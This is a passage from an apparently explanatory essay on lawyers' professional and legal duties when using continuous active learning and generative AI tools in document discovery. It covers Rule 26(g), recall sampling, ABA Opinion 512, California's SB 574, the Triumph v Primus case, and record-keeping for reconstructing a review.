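The committee that drafted Rule 26(g) explained in 1983 that the rule's standard is objective and depends on all the circumstances. A lawyer may rely on what the client and other lawyers say, as long as doing so is appropriate. The committee did not mention software or sampling. According to Bauer (2018), courts used to assume manual review was accurate and defer to the lawyer's judgement unless the requesting party could show a deficiency.

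In the earlier example, nobody read 440,000 of the 500,000 documents, so the signer's belief that the production is adequate has to rest on evidence that the method works, knowledge of how the team applied it, and a test of the result. None of these is enough alone. Good software cannot correct a misleading briefing, and even a careful team will miss documents that a keyword search removed beforehand. A high recall estimate means little if the person judging the sample knew which answer would help.

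A signer can make a real inquiry without understanding logistic regression, but needs to know where the files came from, what the team removed before ranking them, who defined relevance, why the review stopped when it did, and who judged the final sample. A signer who asks only whether the vendor's dashboard shows the review as finished learns almost nothing about the search.

### The dispute over what the rule requires

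Schieneman and Gricks derived duties from Rule 26(g) for five stages of a TAR review. They wrote mainly about tools with a separate training phase, so some of their advice does not apply to CAL.

| Stage | What Schieneman and Gricks derived from the rules | How it applies to CAL |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Raise richness by leaving out unlikely sources and file types | CAL can work at low richness, and culling may remove responsive documents |
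| Disclosure | Rule 26(g) imposes no duty, but lawyers should tell the opponent that they are using TAR | The same advice applies |
| Training | Use a seed set that reflects the full range of relevant documents | The choice of seed usually matters little |
| Stabilization | Choose levels of recall and precision that proportionality supports | Training has no separate end, but lawyers still have to decide when to stop reading |
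| Validation | Estimate recall and precision by sampling | The same test applies |

They argued that if the seed documents used to train the model leave out one kind of relevant document, the model may classify that kind as not relevant. They concluded that a lawyer who accepts this limitation, "knowingly, or even blindly", has not made a reasonable effort to find responsive documents.

Their argument about richness, the share of documents that are relevant, concerns the precision of estimates. Suppose 1 percent of a sample of 2,395 documents is relevant. The margin of error is 0.4 percentage points, so a collection of a million documents could hold between 6,000 and 14,000 relevant ones. Narrowing that margin to a tenth of the estimate would take a sample of about 34,000 documents and nearly two months of reading. A richer collection needs a much smaller sample for the same relative precision.

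Grossman and Cormack replied in *Comments on "The Implications of Rule 26(g)"* (2014). They argued that the rule places no special obligations on lawyers who use TAR, and that the evidence does not support the procedures Schieneman and Gricks prescribed. Herbert Roitblat, who disagreed with them, summarises another part of their case in *Daubert, Rule 26(g) and the eDiscovery Turkey*. They held that lawyers need not always measure the outcome of a review, because measurement is burdensome and can mislead. Lawyers could instead rely on scientific studies of the method, much as judges assess expert evidence under *Daubert* by asking whether the methods behind it are reliable.

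Grossman and Cormack compared a review to roasting a turkey. Roitblat replied that a recipe tested in a laboratory may not predict how the turkey tastes when you cook it at home, and that Grossman and Cormack had overstated the burden of measuring a review's results.

Later evidence supports Grossman and Cormack on training. In the Catalyst experiment, which Gricks helped write up, the choice of seeds rarely made much difference. Tredennick and Noel, in *Comparing Active Learning to Random Sampling*, also rejected the idea that training should start from random documents. They had a commercial interest, because their own company used the approach they favoured.

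The advice on richness needs care because culling a collection may make the estimate more precise but the search worse. Suppose a collection of a million documents holds 10,000 relevant ones, and lawyers cut it to 200,000 documents that include 8,000 of them. Richness rises from 1 to 4 percent. If the review then finds 80 percent of the 8,000, it finds 6,400, or only 64 percent of the original 10,000. Schieneman and Gricks themselves warn that keyword culling can exclude relevant documents.

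They also give an example of how confusing such estimates can be. Biomet, the maker of hip implants, estimated that its 19.5 million documents included about 375,000 relevant ones. After culling and removing duplicates, it had 2.5 million documents and estimated that these included more than 410,000 relevant ones. The two figures are compatible because the first estimate had a margin of error of over 100,000 either way. A lawyer who ignored that margin would think the figures contradicted each other, since removing documents can't increase the number of relevant ones.

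Schieneman, Gricks and Roitblat have the better argument on measuring results, because studies test particular software with particular reviewers, and a firm may use different ones. In a 2020 guide, Grossman and Cormack wrote that no recognised body certified TAR tools or validation methods, and they recommended taking a blind sample from every part of the collection. By then, the remaining disagreement was mostly about whether the law requires such a test.

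Rule 26(g) does not mention statistical tests, and what counts as reasonable depends on the case. A lawyer who has read all 3,000 documents in a small dispute can sign honestly without a recall estimate. In a large CAL review, where most of the collection is unread, it is hard to see what besides a recall estimate could support the lawyer's belief that the search was adequate.

### Competence and supervision

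Lawyers also answer to the authorities that license them. Most American states base their professional rules on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Rule 1.1 requires competence, and a comment added in 2012 extends this to understanding the benefits and risks of relevant technology. A lawyer who does not understand CAL can learn enough to supervise it, bring in someone who understands it, or turn down the work.

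Under Rule 5.1, supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers below them, including contract reviewers, follow the professional rules. Rule 5.3 gives them a similar duty for non-lawyers, including outside companies. One of its comments gives the example of a document management company that runs a database for a large lawsuit, which is much of what a discovery vendor does.

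These rules do not make a supervisor automatically liable for every mistake. A reviewer who miscodes one email does not put the case lawyer in breach. But a lawyer's efforts would be hard to call reasonable if nobody could notice that one barrister was coding 97 percent of a batch as relevant while a colleague coded 3 percent.

Misunderstanding a vendor's software can cause as much trouble as failing to supervise reviewers. In 2017 a lawyer for Wells Fargo accidentally sent an opponent confidential information about tens of thousands of the bank's wealthy clients. The lawyer explained in a court filing that the vendor's review screen displayed only a limited number of documents at once, so the lawyer checked the first thousand, believing they were the full set. The production needed someone who understood both the software, as the vendor did, and what was confidential, as the lawyer did.

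ABA Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. It is advisory, but state regulators often follow the ABA's guidance. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the tool they use can and cannot do, but they do not have to become experts in the technology. Firms should set clear policies on using generative AI and train their staff. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task.

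The opinion gives an example close to document review. A lawyer who uses a generative tool to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate when compared with the contracts. The opinion therefore accepts sampling as a form of verification. However, the test is reliable only if the sample represents the documents under review. A tool that performed well on one client's contracts may do badly on another client's text messages.

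The opinion does not cover ordinary CAL, which generates no text. But the duties the opinion is based on, in Rules 1.1, 5.1 and 5.3, apply whatever software a lawyer uses.

### California's SB 574

California has now put some of these duties into a statute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 574 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), prohibits lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. Lawyers who use such tools to assist them must:

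- keep confidential, personal and other nonpublic information out of any system that is open to unauthorised people
- take reasonable steps to verify the accuracy of the output and correct errors in any material they use
- disclose the use of generative AI to the court for all documents submitted to it

The law almost certainly does not cover ordinary CAL. It defines generative AI as a system that "can generate derived synthetic content", such as text or images, that resembles its training data. A CAL model based on logistic regression returns only a score. The law does not mention ranking or classification.

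A tool such as aiR does fall within the definition, because it uses a language model that writes reasons for its decisions. The definition depends on what a system can do, so a firm could not avoid the law by asking the model only for a category. The law would also partly cover a CAL review if lawyers used a language model's decisions to train the ranking.

As a result, the new duties depend on the type of software, not on how much lawyers delegate to it. The statute would not apply if a firm let S-CAL choose documents for production without anyone reading them, but it would apply if the firm used aiR and reviewers read every document it selected. Firms that use CAL still have the older duties of competence and reasonable diligence, which the California State Assembly listed as existing law when it analysed the bill.

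The duty to tell the court will rarely apply to a production, because the documents normally go to the opponent. It could apply later, if a lawyer files a motion that relies on a generative tool's summary of those documents. SB 574 also requires a lawyer responsible for a court filing to personally verify every citation in it. The section containing this rule expressly excludes discovery responses. Arnold & Porter note that law firms are normally jointly responsible for breaches of the citation rule, while the duties on using AI have no equivalent provision.

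The hardest question is whether letting a language model make the final decision on responsiveness counts as delegating the practice of law. SB 574 does not define the phrase. In a related case about a contract reviewer's claim for overtime pay, *Lola v. Skadden* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York reasoned that someone whose tasks a machine could perform entirely is not practising law. On that view, routine responsiveness coding might be safe to delegate. But the court was applying North Carolina law and had to accept the reviewer's description of the work as mechanical. A request that depends on whether a company "recklessly disregarded" its duties clearly needs legal judgement, though a lawyer who writes the criteria and tests the results can argue that they supplied it.

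### Triumph Controls v Primus

An English court examined these problems in *Triumph Controls v Primus* in February 2018. Triumph had bought an aircraft-parts business from Primus in 2013. It later sued for US$65 million, alleging breaches of warranty, according to Fenwick Elliott's *Should the court intervene to correct alleged deficiencies in electronic disclosure?* (2018). The two sides agreed on keywords, which matched about 450,000 of Triumph's documents.

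Triumph had said in a court questionnaire that it would review all the matches manually. The legal news service Out-Law reports that the questionnaire did not mention computer-assisted review, a general English term that includes CAL. Triumph reviewed about 230,000 documents and left the other 220,000 unread, relying on software and a sampling exercise that suggested only 0.38 percent of them would be relevant.

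The judge, Peter Coulson, was not satisfied that anyone could check this figure. According to Mondaq's *Disclosure Triumph Controls v Primus*, he found that neither the software review nor the sampling had been transparent or independently verifiable. Triumph had decided on its own to use the software and never gave relevant details of "how the CAR was set up or how it was operated".

Coulson also criticised how Triumph had staffed the review. *Disclosure* (Buglass, 2018) quotes him as saying that "perhaps" ten paralegals and four associates had been involved, apparently with no senior lawyer overseeing them. In *Pyrrho*, the High Court had approved such software partly because it would apply a senior lawyer's judgement consistently, but Triumph could not identify a senior lawyer whose judgement its software had applied.

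The absence of a senior lawyer may matter less technically for CAL. In simulations, several reviewers who disagreed with the expert still produced a good ranking, and Grossman and Cormack reject the belief that a senior lawyer must hand-pick the training documents. The absence is a much stronger criticism of management, because fourteen people can easily apply several definitions of relevance, and somebody has to notice, choose one and explain the choice to the court.

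The 0.38 percent estimate also didn't show what share of the relevant documents the review had missed. It implies about 840 relevant documents among the 220,000 left unread. Those would be under 8 percent of all relevant documents if reviewers had found 10,000 in the first group, but almost half if they had found only 1,000.

Coulson ordered the two sides to agree on a method for manually reviewing a sample of 25 percent of the unread documents. That is 55,000 documents, or nearly 1,400 hours of work at 40 documents an hour. If Triumph's estimate was right, the reviewers would find about 210 relevant ones.

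A much smaller test could have checked the estimate. In a random sample of 2,400 documents, a rate of 0.38 percent would produce about nine relevant ones, which would put the total between roughly 380 and 1,570. If a lawyer outside the original team had judged such a sample blind, and Triumph had shared the results at the time, the court could have verified them. However, the larger review would also recover about a quarter of any relevant documents that Triumph had left unread.

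HSF Kramer's *Manual disclosure review ordered due to concerns over party's computer assisted review* (2018) concludes that English courts will examine in detail how a party set up and used its software. Triumph's main difficulty was that it had told the court and its opponent it would use one method, used another, and could not show that the second one worked. The decision does not suggest that Triumph hid anything.

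### Whether delegation leaves nobody responsible

Some people worry that when lawyers share a review with contractors and software, nobody can be blamed for a missing document. They argue that a person is responsible for an omission only if that person could have known about it and prevented it, and that nobody in the review meets this condition. The case lawyer never saw the document, the reviewers read only what the software gave them, the vendor did not know what the case was about, and the client did not know how the lawyers were searching.

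The description of what each person knew is often accurate for a single missed email, but much less accurate for the process that missed it, because most failures leave signs somebody could have seen.

| What went wrong | Who could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| The team never collected an old server | The client, and the case lawyer by asking its staff | Collect the files and add them to the review |
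| Keywords removed a whole subject | The case lawyer, by sampling the culled documents | Widen the search terms or drop them |
| The briefing misstated the request | The case lawyer, or a reviewer who questioned it | Correct the guidance and recode |
| One reviewer drifted | The review manager, from shared documents and coding rates | Settle the definition and recheck that reviewer's work |
| The software could not read scanned files | The vendor, from its processing records | Extract the text or send the files to people |
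| The review stopped too early | The case lawyer, from a blind sample | Resume the review |

The case lawyer could have discovered most of these failures, often by asking a question or ordering a sample. That is a good reason to make a lawyer sign the response. The signature gives one person a reason to check whether others have done their work, though it does not mean that the lawyer caused every error.

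Reviewers are responsible for reading carefully and asking questions when the guidance is unclear. They usually cannot see the whole ranking or decide when the review stops, so blaming them for documents they never received would be unfair. A paired reviewer who notices a persistent disagreement and ignores it has less excuse.

A vendor's responsibility comes mainly from its contract, since it does not sign the response and the bar cannot discipline it. Lawyers should therefore specify what the vendor must report. The most useful requirement would cover failures that only the vendor can see, such as files with no readable text or a software update that changed the ranking. Lawyers cannot treat a vendor's reputation as proof that its product works. Grossman and Cormack argue that they should judge such tools by transparent empirical evidence.

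The client knows where its records are and often controls the budget. If it hides a server or insists on stopping the review to save money, it shares the blame, and the court can sanction it directly. In *Qualcomm*, the company had to pay even after the court excused its lawyers. English law makes the client's role more explicit. When a court orders standard disclosure, as it did in *Triumph*, the party itself makes a statement describing its search and certifying that it has met its duty. Its solicitors must try to make sure it understands that duty.

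A review will miss some documents even when everyone does their job. In the example of 500,000 documents, about 1,100 responsive ones remain among the unread files, and there may be nobody at fault for missing any particular one. Such misses are legally acceptable because the law requires a reasonable search, not a complete one. The requesting party bears the loss, although it had no part in choosing the producing party's search method.

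A stronger version of the worry is that people are formally responsible but nobody can hold them to it. *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech* quotes a warning by the law professors David Freeman Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach (2020) that automated discovery might "prove less amenable to oversight" than a review in which people read the documents. Sanctions depend on someone discovering the failure, and opponents see little of the review. However, a manual review can be just as hard to inspect. If a tired lawyer skims past an email, the only record is usually the wrong code. If somebody keeps the records, a CAL system can preserve the document's score, the reviewer's name, the time of the decision and everything the model had learned by then.

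### Whether lawyers can question the tools they use

In *AI, Professionals, and Professional Work*, Mulligan and Kluttz (2019) raised concerns about confusion over who is responsible when legal practice uses predictive software, and about lawyers relying on it too much or too little. For the published study, *Automated Decision Support Technologies and the Legal Profession* (2019), they interviewed people who develop and sell discovery software and legal professionals who decide whether and how to use it. These professionals reported depending on technical specialists, in their own firms and increasingly at vendors, to judge which tools were suitable.

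Kluttz and Mulligan concluded that lawyers and judges should not have to assess such tools by themselves. They pointed to medicine, where experts review a new device before doctors can use it. They also argued that designers should make the tools contestable, meaning that lawyers can see, question and change the choices built into the software. Otherwise, a technician's default setting may determine what is relevant or proportionate without any lawyer noticing that there was a decision to make.

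Interviews can show how people in the field describe their work, but not how often lawyers wrongly rely on software. Such reliance is still a plausible concern, given the lack of certified tools.

One reply is that lawyers have always relied on other people's judgements. A partner who signs a response has rarely read every document, even in a manual review. Paralegals run the searches, junior lawyers code the results, and the client's technical staff choose which servers to copy. The drafters of Rule 26(g) expected some of this, since they allowed lawyers to rely on clients and colleagues.

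This shows that delegation is not new, but not that the old reliance was justified. The lawyers in the Blair and Maron experiment trusted experienced paralegals' searches, which found about a fifth of the relevant documents. Relying on software also differs in practice from relying on a person. Most senior lawyers have reviewed documents themselves and know the mistakes a bored junior makes. They can also ask the junior why a document seemed irrelevant. Few know from experience that a CAL model may miss a photographed contract.

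Lawyers can contest ordinary CAL more easily than this suggests, because they can recode documents and, in the simplest models, check which words affected a score. But they usually cannot inspect how a vendor splits text into features or handles long files. Sampling partly addresses this, because it can reveal that the software missed a group of documents even when the lawyer doesn't know why. The lawyer may still need the vendor's help to correct the cause.

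### Records that let someone reconstruct the review

Disputes about a search often begin months after it ended, when the contract reviewers have left and nobody remembers why the team stopped on a particular day. Out-Law quotes advice, given after *Triumph*, to keep an audit trail as the work is done, because a court that finds the process inadequate may order the party to repeat it. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Defense of Process* (2016) aims to help parties prepare for such challenges or avoid them.

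A good test of the records is whether a lawyer who had no part in the review could use them to find out why the party did not produce a given document.

| Why the party did not produce the document | What the records need to contain |
|---|---|
| Nobody collected it | The people, systems and dates searched, and who chose them |
| Culling removed it | The exact search terms and filters, with document counts before and after |
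| It ranked below the stopping point | Its last score, the stopping rule, and who decided to stop and when |
| A reviewer rejected it | The reviewer, the date, the guidance then in force and any later change of code |
| The software could not read it | The error and what people did with the file instead |
| It was privileged | The reason for the claim and who approved it |

The team should also keep the seed, the name and version of the software, its settings, and the order in which reviewers coded the documents. A technician could rerun the whole ranking with these records, AutoTAR's published code, and a record of its random choices. This may be impossible with a commercial product, because the vendor can update the model between the review and the dispute. The team should export the scores when the review stops, while they still match what the reviewers saw. In a prompt-based review, the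 team should also keep every version of the prompt and the results each version produced.

Validation records should include every sample, with the judge's decisions and a note of what the judge knew beforehand. If the team tested the review five times and passed once, the records should include the four failures. Without them, a later reader would give the final result too much weight.

The most important records are short notes, written at the time, of decisions and the reasons for them. A log may show that someone changed the guidance on March 3 and that 200 codes changed the next day, but not whether a judge had widened the request or a manager wanted fewer documents. Lawyers may hesitate to write these notes in case the opponent obtains them. They can reduce that risk by keeping the facts of the process in one file and their views about the strength of the case in another, so that they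 can give a court the first without revealing the second.
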